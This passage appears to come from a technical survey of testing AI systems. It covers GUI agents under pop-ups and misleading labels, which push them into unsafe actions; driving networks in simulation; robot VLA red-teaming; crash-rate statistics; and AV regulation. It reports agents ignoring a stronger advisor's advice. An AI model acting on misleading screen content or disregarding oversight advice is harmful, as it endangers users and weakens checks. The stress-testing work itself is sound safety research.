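A checker helps more when it has evidence the first model lacked, just as radar helps a camera in fog more than lidar does. Pitre and colleagues studied debates between agents and found that letting the agents look up documents cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. An agent may also ignore advice from a stronger model. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) found that in failed attempts to repair software, agents had often ignored advice, and that faulty checking remained common.

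### Agents that read screens

Some agents operate a computer or phone as a person does, by looking at the screen and then clicking or typing. A pop-up or a rotated screen can interfere with what these agents see, as glare or dirt does for a car's camera, and can also change what a click does.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, tested seven such agents on 207 everyday tasks, with and without disturbances. They used 42 kinds, including pop-ups, larger fonts, delays, misleading labels and incoming calls. Six agents ran on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8. An agent had three attempts at each task, with at most ten steps per attempt, and passed if one attempt succeeded. The results for four of the agents were:

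| Agent | Device | Passed undisturbed | Passed disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Operating Computer | Desktop | 85.6% | 71.4% |
| WebVoyager | Desktop | 31.3% | 17.9% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Phone | 40.0% | 25.7% |
| AppAgent | Phone | 40.0% | 8.6% |

All seven agents got worse. The two phone agents each completed 14 of 35 tasks on clean screens, but one fell to 9, losing about a third of its successes, and the other fell to 3, losing almost four-fifths. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 35 phone tasks.

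Disturbances also made the agents less safe. The share of runs without an unsafe action fell from 98.6% to 78.6% for Claude Computer Use, and from 100% to 54.3% for AppAgent.

Changes in appearance reduced the number of passed tasks the least, by 16.0%, compared with 23.1% for changes in how the interface reacts, 26.7% for misleading content and 35.3% for delays and interruptions. An agent may choose the right button from a screenshot but click after a pop-up has covered it. The model's choice is correct for that screenshot, and the click lands where the model directed it. An open-loop test with fixed screenshots can't expose this failure.

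Users would see lower success rates than these pass rates, since they normally give an agent one attempt. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the 71.4% for Self-Operating Computer could correspond to a success rate as low as 34% per attempt. The results for single disturbances are much less certain. For instance, no task succeeded when there were incoming calls, but 35 phone tasks spread evenly over seven disturbances would leave only five for each.

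GPT-5.5 also graded the runs, including those of the six agents that use it, which is a reason for caution because models share errors. In a pilot study, though, its pass decisions matched human judgments 94% of the time, and grading that was equally lenient with and without disturbances would not cause the drop in performance between the two conditions.

Models can also misread a screen that has no pop-ups. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested three fairly small models that locate items on a screen. Such models score above 85% on standard tests, but accuracy fell by 27 to 56 percentage points when the instruction described an item by its position relative to others instead of naming it. Setting the browser's zoom to 70% also significantly reduced accuracy. Training one model further on altered examples made it worse.

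Most of these tests use artificial or brief disturbances. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly tested lasting differences in how users personalize their screens. A pop-up interferes with one task, but an agent that can't handle how someone has arranged an app may fail that person every time.

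## Do failures found in simulation also happen in the real world?

Most of the driving and robot failures described so far happened in a simulator, and some of them might never happen in the real world. An engineer who investigates one of those loses some time. Real failures that the simulator can't produce are more dangerous, because they may end up in the finished product.

Simulated images lack much of the noise, blur and texture of camera images. Simulated physics and traffic also differ from the real ones. Suppose a simulated road has a friction coefficient of 0.75 and the real road has 0.6. At 50 km/h, braking takes 13.1 metres in the simulator and 16.4 metres on the road, so a pedestrian 15 metres ahead is safe only in the simulator. Open-loop scores differ from closed-loop behaviour even if every image comes from a real camera.

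### Small steering errors that add up

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) measured the first and last of these gaps. They used three networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, trained on real dashcam video to steer a car from camera images.

To compare simulated and real images, they matched simulated drives with stretches of real video that had almost the same steering angles, and found 92 pairs. They called a pair consistent if a network's average steering error differed by no more than 2.5 degrees between the two. The share of consistent pairs was 95.6% for Autumn, 96.7% for Komanda and 66.3% for Chauffeur. In all of Chauffeur's inconsistent pairs, the error was larger in simulation, possibly because the network depended on the texture of real images.

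Ul Haq and colleagues go too far in concluding that simulated images are a reliable substitute for real ones. The networks' average errors on the real video were only about 0.9 to 1.4 degrees, so an error could double in simulation and still count as consistent with the real one. The real video was also entirely sunny, so the comparison doesn't cover simulated rain or fog.

They then ran 90 simulated scenes both ways. A network passed the open-loop test if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre:

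| Network | Passed both | Passed open-loop only | Passed closed-loop only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The two tests disagreed in 46% to 63% of scenes, depending on the network. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the network passed the open-loop test but failed the closed-loop test. In the other two, it failed only the open-loop test, because the road was too short for the car to drift far enough to fail the closed-loop test.

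An open-loop test can miss small errors that add up when the network is steering. A car that points one degree away from the direction of its lane drifts a metre sideways in 57 metres, which takes about 7 seconds at 30 km/h. In an open-loop test, the next recorded frame puts the car back where the human driver had it, so the drift never builds up. In one scene, the error was below one degree in every frame, but when the network was steering, the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane.

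Passing the open-loop test was weak evidence that a network would pass in the closed loop. Across the three networks, 83% of all closed-loop runs failed, compared with 77% for scenes that had passed the open-loop test. Failing the open-loop test was more informative, since 97% of the scenes that failed it also failed in the closed loop, but the networks drove so poorly that most would have failed anyway.

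Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as straight roads or rain, in which open-loop tests could replace closed-loop ones. No rule they found was more than 71% accurate at predicting whether the two kinds of test would agree. All the closed-loop runs were simulated, so the study shows what open-loop tests miss but not how the networks would have driven on a real road.

### Asking a second simulator

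A tester without a real car can at least check whether a failure also occurs in a different simulator. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, call two simulators used this way "digital siblings". They generated roads in each of two open-source simulators, tested a lane-keeping network on every road in both, and reported a failure only if it occurred in both. The pair predicted failures better than either simulator alone.

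However, Biagiola and colleagues compared the failures the siblings predicted with those of a "digital twin", not a real car. The twin was a simulation built to copy one particular vehicle, an electric model car at 1:16 scale. The researchers had also trained or fine-tuned the networks to run in both simulators and in the twin, which removes part of the image gap before the test begins.

Requiring a failure to appear in both simulators is a sensible way to filter out one simulator's quirks, but it can make a red team discard real failures. If only one simulator models tyre grip well, a real skid will appear only in that one. Failures that appear in only one simulator should therefore be listed for physical testing instead of discarded. The two simulators can also share an error. For example, if neither models water on the lens, both will show the car coping with rain.

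### Why studies disagree about lighting

Studies differ widely on how much lighting changes harm robot policies compared with other changes. According to Cowling, lighting is among the most damaging changes in the simulated benchmark The Colosseum, but much less damaging than a change of camera viewpoint in LIBERO-Plus, a robustness test based on LIBERO. He notes that *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found lighting among the easier changes on a real robot.

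Automatic exposure may explain part of the difference. A simulator usually darkens the image directly, whereas a real camera can make up for most of the lost light by adjusting its exposure, as it most likely did in Cowling's experiment. A real-robot study that leaves exposure on automatic may therefore be testing a much milder change than you would expect from its lux readings.

This can't be the whole explanation. Xie and colleagues also ran simulations, and they report that the order of difficulty was consistent between simulation and the real robot. If exposure control were what made lighting easy on the real arm, lighting should have ranked as harder in their simulator. Exposure control also can't explain a difference between The Colosseum and LIBERO-Plus, since both are simulated. (Those two may not even conflict, because lighting could be one of the worst changes and still do much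 less damage than moving the camera.)

The size of each change probably matters at least as much. There is no common scale for comparing camera movement with dimming, so the ranking depends on how much a benchmark changes each one. For example, a benchmark that nearly switches off the lamp but only nudges the camera will rank lighting first. The kind of lighting change matters too. Automatic exposure mostly corrects the overall brightness, but it doesn't remove a hard shadow across the table or a bright reflection beside the bowl. Cowling didn't test hard shadows or glare.

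A tester could separate these causes by running the same policy in a simulator, with and without a model of automatic exposure, and on a real arm, with automatic and with locked exposure. If the camera accounts for the disagreement, the simulator results without the exposure model should match the real results with locked exposure, and the simulator results with the model should match the real results with automatic exposure.

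### Twenty trials on a real arm

Zhao and colleagues followed up Q-DEG, their search for varied scenes that make a VLA fail, with trials on a Kinova JACO arm. The arm had to grasp a bowl at the centre of the table in one task and a bowl next to a plate in the other. They built simulated copies of both tasks and trained π0.5 on 40 simulated demonstrations of each.

Q-DEG and the two simpler search methods then each had 832 simulated attempts to find difficult scenes. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on the successful attempts from each method. They gave a fourth copy the same amount of extra training on the original demonstrations, so that longer training alone could not explain an advantage. The four models made 160 attempts in total on the real arm, with 20 per model at each task. An attempt succeeded if the gripper was around the rim of the correct bowl within three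 minutes. This criterion is lenient because a robot that reaches the bowl may still drop it.

The model trained on Q-DEG's scenes moved to the correct bowl more consistently than the others, whose errors clustered. In the second task, the model without red-team training often went to an empty area to the upper right of the bowl, and the one trained on scenes from plain CMA-ES often ended up to the lower right. Zhao and colleagues infer that these models had learned fixed locations from their training scenes. That seems plausible, since random errors would be scattered around the bowl.

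Twenty attempts are enough to detect a large improvement but not to rank similar models, because a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

The trials show that training on simulated failures can help a real robot, but not that the failures themselves also happen in the real world, because the team didn't recreate on the table the scenes in which the VLA had failed. *Geometric Red-Teaming* did test its deformed shapes on a real arm, as described earlier, and success fell there too. *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation* (2026) also tested its failures on a real robot and reports results consistent with simulation. Its program, Q-DIG, searches for wordings of an instruction that make a VLA fail, and the wording is the same in a simulator as in a laboratory. A failure caused by a particular lamp position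 must also persist despite the differences between simulated and real images.

To measure how well simulation results match real ones, a tester would rebuild in the real world some scenes that the policy failed in simulation and some that it handled. Rebuilding only the failures shows how many of them also happen in the real world, but not how many real failures the simulator missed.

### Simulators that generate video

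In a conventional simulator, someone has to model every object and specify how it moves. A learned world simulator is a neural network trained on a large amount of video. It generates the next images in response to the robot's actions, so testers can use it for closed-loop tests.

The best published comparison of simulated and real runs comes from Google DeepMind, which used its own video model to test its own robot policies. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings to predict the images from four cameras around a two-armed robot. They checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials.

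The simulator accurately ranked eight versions of a policy in scenes similar to the training data. Choromanski and colleagues then made the scenes less familiar by adding a coloured cloth on the table, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or a new object that the robot had to pick up. An image editor changed the overhead picture, and a second version of Veo generated matching views for the other three cameras. The team recreated each edited scene with real objects and ran the policies there too.

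For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the correlation between predicted and real success rates across the kinds of change was 0.86. The team also used a measure of ranking errors, the mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ vᵢⱼ

Here vᵢⱼ is 0 if the simulator puts conditions i and j in the right order, and otherwise it is the difference between their real success rates. The result was 0.06. With four conditions, one swapped pair whose real success rates differ by 12 percentage points would give this value.

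The simulator got the order nearly right, with the new object hardest, then the cloth, then the toys. But the correlation is based on only four kinds of change, and four pairs of unrelated numbers would have a correlation of 0.86 or more about 7% of the time. The predicted success rates were also lower than the real ones, so a tester can use the simulator to decide which change to worry about, but not to estimate how often the robot will fail. The team didn't vary the lighting, so their results don't settle the disagreement about it.

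The method of Majumdar and colleagues predicts failure from the first image alone, while a generated video also shows what goes wrong. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot headed for a banana, which was more familiar.

The team also searched for dangerous behaviour. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand on the way to the block. When told to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. This is direct evidence that a generated failure can also happen on a real robot, but the examples were selected. To calculate how often predicted hazards recur, we would need to count all those the team tried to reproduce, including the ones that didn't recur.

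The simulator has trouble with contact, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. Each run lasts only eight seconds, and people had to judge the videos.

Waymo (2026) describes a similar simulator for driving, based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive environments. The simulator produces lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the weather or time of day with a written instruction, move other road users, or send the car down a different route from the one it took. The simulator can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would record. Waymo calls the results highly realistic but gives no figures for how closely they match real drives.

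### Why rare events are the hardest to generate

Waymo presents rare events as a main strength of its simulator. Its examples include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, and an elephant, and it says the model can simulate situations that its cars have never encountered. This is attractive to a red team because it can't produce events like a tornado on demand for a road test.

Testers also have the least reason to trust the output in these situations. The model learned what a flood looks like from ordinary video, which contains no lidar data, so it has to infer the lidar scan from what it learned in other scenes. If the generated scan lacks the holes that real water leaves, the car passes a test that is easier than the real flood. The behaviour may also be wrong, for instance if the generated elephant ignores a car that would make a real one charge.

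For common events, engineers can find such errors by comparing the simulation with recordings, but they have no recordings of events the fleet has never encountered.

Searching for failures makes this worse, because the search is rewarded for any failure, including one that the generator caused. Suppose one generated scene in 10,000 causes a crash that exposes a real weakness, and one in 1,000 causes a crash through a generator error, such as an object appearing in front of the car. Ten out of eleven crashes would then be false. An optimiser could produce a higher share of false crashes than random sampling if it learned which scenes lead to generator errors.

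Developers could measure part of the problem by choosing a kind of event that their cars have recorded, such as encounters with large tumbleweeds, and leaving it out of the generator's training data. They would then generate the event, run the driving software on the recorded and generated versions, and compare its reactions. The general video used to train a model like Genie 3 may already include tumbleweeds, so the lidar data would be the fairer test. A good result would apply only to events about as unusual as the omitted one, so a test with tumbleweeds would not cover much rarer events such as tornadoes.

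## How much testing is enough, and what do standards and regulators ask for?

Even if every simulated crash could also happen on a real road, the share of crashes in a search wouldn't show how often the system would crash in ordinary driving, because the search is designed to find dangerous scenes.

### From a count of crashes to a crash rate

Suppose a tester simulates 2,000 drives, half of them in fog. The car crashes 40 times in fog and once in clear air, which gives a raw crash rate of 41/2,000, or 2.05%. But if only 0.1% of real drives are foggy, fog is 500 times as common in the test as on the road.

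Importance weighting corrects for this. The tester gives each failed run a weight, w, and adds up the weights:

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

P(fail) ≈ (1/N) · Σ w(xᵢ), summed over the failed runs

Here p(x) is the probability of conditions x in real use, q(x) is the probability with which the tester chose them, and N is the number of runs. A crash in fog has weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and a crash in clear air has weight 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The estimated rate is (40 × 0.002 + 1 × 1.998)/2,000, or about 0.10%, a twentieth of the raw rate.

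The single crash in clear air accounts for 96% of that estimate. One crash in 1,000 runs is weak evidence, since the 95% confidence interval for the clear-air rate is 0.0025% to 0.56%. The tester needs more clear-air drives to estimate the overall rate precisely, even though the foggy drives were much better at exposing the car's weakness.

Zhong and colleagues list one study that used this kind of sampling on OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in the CARLA simulator. The method is harder to apply to many of the searches described earlier, because the tester has to know q. Q-DEG, for example, repairs scenes after drawing them, so the probability of the final scene is hard to calculate.

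The tester must also sample every region where the system might fail. If all 2,000 drives had been in fog, the estimate would have missed the clear-air crash, whatever the weights. One safeguard is to draw a fifth of all runs from ordinary conditions. Then q(x) is never less than a fifth of p(x), so no weight can exceed 5.

### When nobody knows how common the fog is

The weights depend on p(x), which may be little more than a guess. The table shows how the estimated crash rate changes with the share of foggy drives, if the car crashes on 4% of them:

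| Share of drives in fog | Rate if 1 in 1,000 clear drives ends in a crash | Rate if 1 in 1,000,000 clear drives ends in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 0.14% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 0.49% | 0.40% |

Putting the frequency of fog at 0.1% instead of 1% changes the estimated failure rate by about a third for the car that also crashes fairly often in clear air, and almost tenfold for the better car. The better a system gets at ordinary driving, the more its estimated failure rate depends on how often rare conditions occur.

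It is harder to estimate how often conditions occur together. If 5% of trips have a low sun and 10% have a wet road, the share with both could be anywhere from 0 to 5%. Multiplying the two gives 0.5%, but that assumes they are independent, and the sun often comes out after a shower. Weather stations record fog and rain, but nobody keeps similar records of how often a robot's owner leaves a bottle in the path of its arm.

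The simulated fog also has to match the fog in real drives. If it is denser than most real fog, the 4% is too high for ordinary foggy drives, and the weighted rate will be wrong even if the 0.1% is right.

When p is uncertain, testers should report the rate for each condition separately. An operator in a foggy port can then combine the 4% and the 0.1% with local weather data, which isn't possible with a single overall figure.

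### What a clean record is worth

If a system fails in each trial with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

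Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so an automated fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

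Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes far longer. Zhong and colleagues cite a figure of more than 11 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that a car is 20% safer. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 120 deaths and the safer car about 96. Chance can easily move the second number by 10 in either direction, so the test has to be that long to detect the difference reliably.

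Testing for more frequent events takes fewer miles. Zhong and colleagues also give a rate of 4.1 accidents per million miles for human drivers, and about 730,000 accident-free miles could show that a car matches it. But a car that rarely has minor collisions could still be bad at avoiding fatal ones.

The calculation assumes that the test miles resemble the miles the car will drive later. If 0.1% of the 275 million miles were foggy, the car would have driven 275,000 miles in fog. With no deaths in those miles, the tester could conclude only that the death rate in fog is below 1.09 per 100,000 miles, a limit a thousand times higher than the overall one. Similarly, after a software update, the old miles count for the new version only if the update made nothing worse.

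Simulated miles are easy to accumulate, and according to Zhong and colleagues, Waymo had reported more than 15 billion of them by 2021. That exceeds the 11 billion above, but more miles reduce only the statistical error. If the simulator doesn't model water on the lens, driving more miles in it won't show how the system handles that condition.

### Testing only the dangerous moments

Importance weighting can also shorten tests. If the car in the first example crashed only in fog, a tester could run only foggy drives, see a crash about every 25 drives instead of every 25,000, and give each crash a weight of 0.001 to get the right overall rate.

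*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) applied this idea to traffic. The simulated drivers around the car behave normally most of the time, but a neural network makes them attempt a risky manoeuvre, such as a sudden cut-in, when it is most likely to expose a weakness. The team trained the network only on safety-critical moments, because most ordinary driving contains nothing it could learn from. The results are then weighted to correct for the extra risk. Feng and colleagues report that this makes the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also drove a real car on test tracks among simulated vehicles.

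If those factors applied to the 275 million miles, a fleet would need to drive between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. However, the result depends on the model of normal traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulated ones, the estimated rate of cut-in crashes will be about half the true rate. Running the same simulator without the acceleration can confirm the weights but not the traffic model.

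The method can also give a result that is too low but looks precise. If the network has learned to provoke cut-in crashes, it may create the situation behind another kind of crash so rarely that the sample contains no crashes of that kind. The tester cannot tell from the data that they are missing.

The track tests are weak evidence about the sensor conditions in this report. A real lidar gets no echo from a simulated car, so the software has to receive that car's position as data. This setup can show how the test vehicle reacts to traffic whose position it receives, but not whether it would detect that traffic in fog.

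### When to stop

A tester can pass almost any system by repeating the test until it succeeds. A system that fails 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 59 runs in a row. If the team may restart the count after each failure, and makes ten attempts without fixing anything, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 39%. The team should therefore set the number of runs in advance and report every attempt.

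Sequential tests let the tester check the result after every run without this problem. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard version in the 1940s. Suppose a 5% failure rate is unacceptable and 1% is fine. The tester starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.99/0.95 after each pass, and multiplies it by 0.01/0.05 after each failure. The tester accepts the system when the score reaches 18 and rejects it when the score falls to 0.105. These thresholds limit the risk of accepting a bad system to about 5% and the risk of rejecting a good one to about 10%.

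A system with no failures passes after 71 runs. One failure raises the requirement to 110 passes, and two failures in the first 25 runs end the test. A bad system therefore tends to fail quickly, which saves track time.

A red team looking for new failures needs a different rule, because it wants to know what it hasn't found. The Good–Turing estimate, named after two wartime codebreakers, uses the kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once:

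chance that the next run shows a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of runs)

If 1,000 random runs produce twelve kinds of failure, and five of those appeared only once, the chance that the next run will show a new kind is about 0.5%. This estimate depends on how the team defines a kind of failure. A team that counts all collisions as one kind will soon have seen every kind more than once and will conclude that it has finished testing.

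The formula also assumes that every run comes from the same distribution, but a search deliberately changes that distribution. If a search has found nothing new in its last 500 runs, it may have found everything or be stuck in one part of the search space.

Another option is to have two teams search independently. If one finds 20 weaknesses, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15/10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. But teams that use the same simulator tend to find the same easy failures, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

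### What has to be tested, and what a maker may argue

None of the main standards prescribes a number of failure-free miles. ISO 21448, ISO 34502, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 are voluntary, although a law or a contract can refer to them. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is binding for driverless vehicles. The United Nations (2026) has circulated a draft regulation with a wider reach, and Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, compares the UN's approach with American law. In December 2026 the position was:

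| Rules | Legal force | Bad sensor conditions | Leaving the ODD | Component interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Tested in cases the maker selects | Tested where the maker's analysis finds a hazard | Whole system tested in cases the maker selects |
| ISO 34502 | Voluntary | Tested as perception scenarios | Not the main focus | No category of their own |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Argued, with tests as evidence | Argued, with tests as evidence | Argued, with tests as evidence |
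| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Tested for the AI component | Mostly argued | Mostly left to other standards |
| EU regulation | Binding | Partly tested, the rest argued | Safe stop required, authority checks selected cases | Single faults tested, interactions argued |
| UN regulation | Draft | Argued, authority can demand tests | Argued, authority can demand tests | Argued, authority can demand tests |
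| US federal law | No specific rule as of March 2026 | Maker decides | Maker decides | Maker decides |

Under ISO 21448, the maker has to test the sensors, the algorithms and the integrated system in known hazardous scenarios, and show that few unknown ones remain, for instance with long road drives or randomly chosen simulations. The maker sets the acceptable risk and justifies the amount of testing, so the statistics above matter most here.

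ISO 34502 (2022) describes how to build test scenarios for automated driving on motorways. It sorts them by whether the disturbance comes from other traffic, limits of perception, or forces on the vehicle such as a gust of wind. The perception scenarios include rain, glare and dirty sensors. Sorting by cause helps testers cover each cause, but testers who work through the categories separately can miss a failure that needs both glare and a sudden cut-in by another car.

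UL 4600, a 2020 American standard written mainly by Philip Koopman, requires a safety case. This is a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for every claim. The standard gives long lists of hazards that the argument must address but sets no pass mark. A safety case can cover an interaction that no standard test includes, such as Waymo's backlog of remote requests. It can also be well written and wrong, so its value depends heavily on whether the assessor looks for gaps.

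ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers machine learning in road vehicles. It calls for evidence about the training data as well as the trained model, for example that the data cover the operational design domain (ODD). Combination counts like those of Kuhn and colleagues could supply part of that evidence.

### The EU makes some tests compulsory

An EU authority can't approve a driverless vehicle based on simulation alone. It must also carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests where they are relevant to the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), including a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist at 15 km/h. It may use Euro NCAP's pedestrian and cyclist scenarios as guidance, although Euro NCAP's robustness layers count towards a car's star rating, not its approval.

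The European Commission requires tests in different environmental conditions within the ODD. The maker must demonstrate that the vehicle remains safely under control in any untested conditions. For example, an authority could test a shuttle in rain and at dusk, and accept the maker's argument about fog. The maker must also demonstrate "adequate robustness" of perception against bad weather and faulty sensor data, but the clause contains no numerical threshold.

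Some performance rules apply in any weather. If another vehicle cuts in and the gap is closing at 50 km/h, an ordinary driverless car must avoid a collision whenever the gap is more than 1.41 seconds, or about 20 metres. This limit is based on braking at 6 m/s². On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.25, the value Vassilev and colleagues used, braking alone takes about 40 metres. The car can comply only by slowing down in the rain, so that gaps close more slowly.

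The car must recognise the limits of its operational design domain, anticipate when it will leave that domain, and bring itself to a safe stop at the boundary. The authority must check a number of critical scenarios, and the regulation gives reaching the boundary as an example.

Interactions between components get less attention. The authority checks how the vehicle reacts to a fault in any single unit, but the dragging in the Cruise crash required two errors at once. The manufacturer's analysis has to cover interactions with systems such as the brakes, and the authority spot-checks that analysis. STPA is one of the methods the regulation suggests for it. The tests should also confirm that a vehicle doesn't block traffic by stopping too often, but they cover one vehicle, not a fleet.

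A footnote suggests a target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though the maker may use another measure if it can justify it. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate directly would take 30 million hours without a death, or 1,000 vehicles running day and night for almost three and a half years.

The regulation also requires risk to be no higher than with human drivers in every safety-relevant scenario, so a maker can't offset extra crashes in fog with fewer in sunshine. This is a good rule, but a maker can't feasibly prove compliance through driving alone. If human drivers had the same death rate in fog as elsewhere, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles in fog to prove it met the rule there. The maker therefore has to rely on simulation, and on showing that the simulation's results match physical tests.

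Few vehicles have had to pass the EU's tests so far, because the EU limited each type to 1,500 registrations a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited registrations possible only for automated valet parking, at up to 30 km/h. It adds tests such as placing a small object behind a curve or just past a ramp. It also requires the parking function to interact safely with any other automated driving function in the car.

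### The UN draft and American law

The UN's vehicle forum approved two regulations in June 2026: one for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a global technical regulation that also suits countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. UN News expected the framework to enter into force in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). But the UN notice for the first regulation, dated July 30, gives countries six months to object. That regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027, and it won't take effect if more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object.

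Both sets of rules rely on a safety case, audits of the maker's safety management, and monitoring once the vehicles are in use. Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts depended more on these than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Makers must still test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. According to Sidley, the draft global regulation also requires them to describe the weather and lighting in their ODD, but sets no numerical performance requirements.

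An authority can ask for extra tests if the argument doesn't convince it. A strict authority might demand a test of the car in a fog chamber, while a lenient one might accept a simulation. UN working groups have been drafting guidance on what evidence to accept, and a revised version is due in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

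I would not expect a fixed list of tests to solve this, because makers would tune their cars to it.

The global regulation does not change American law by itself, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt its text. In March 2026 the United States had no federal regulation specific to automated driving systems. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority and replace the differing state rules with a federal framework.

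Until such a rule exists, NHTSA mostly acts after something has gone wrong, as in its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. That system requires a supervising driver, so rules for fully automated driving wouldn't cover it.
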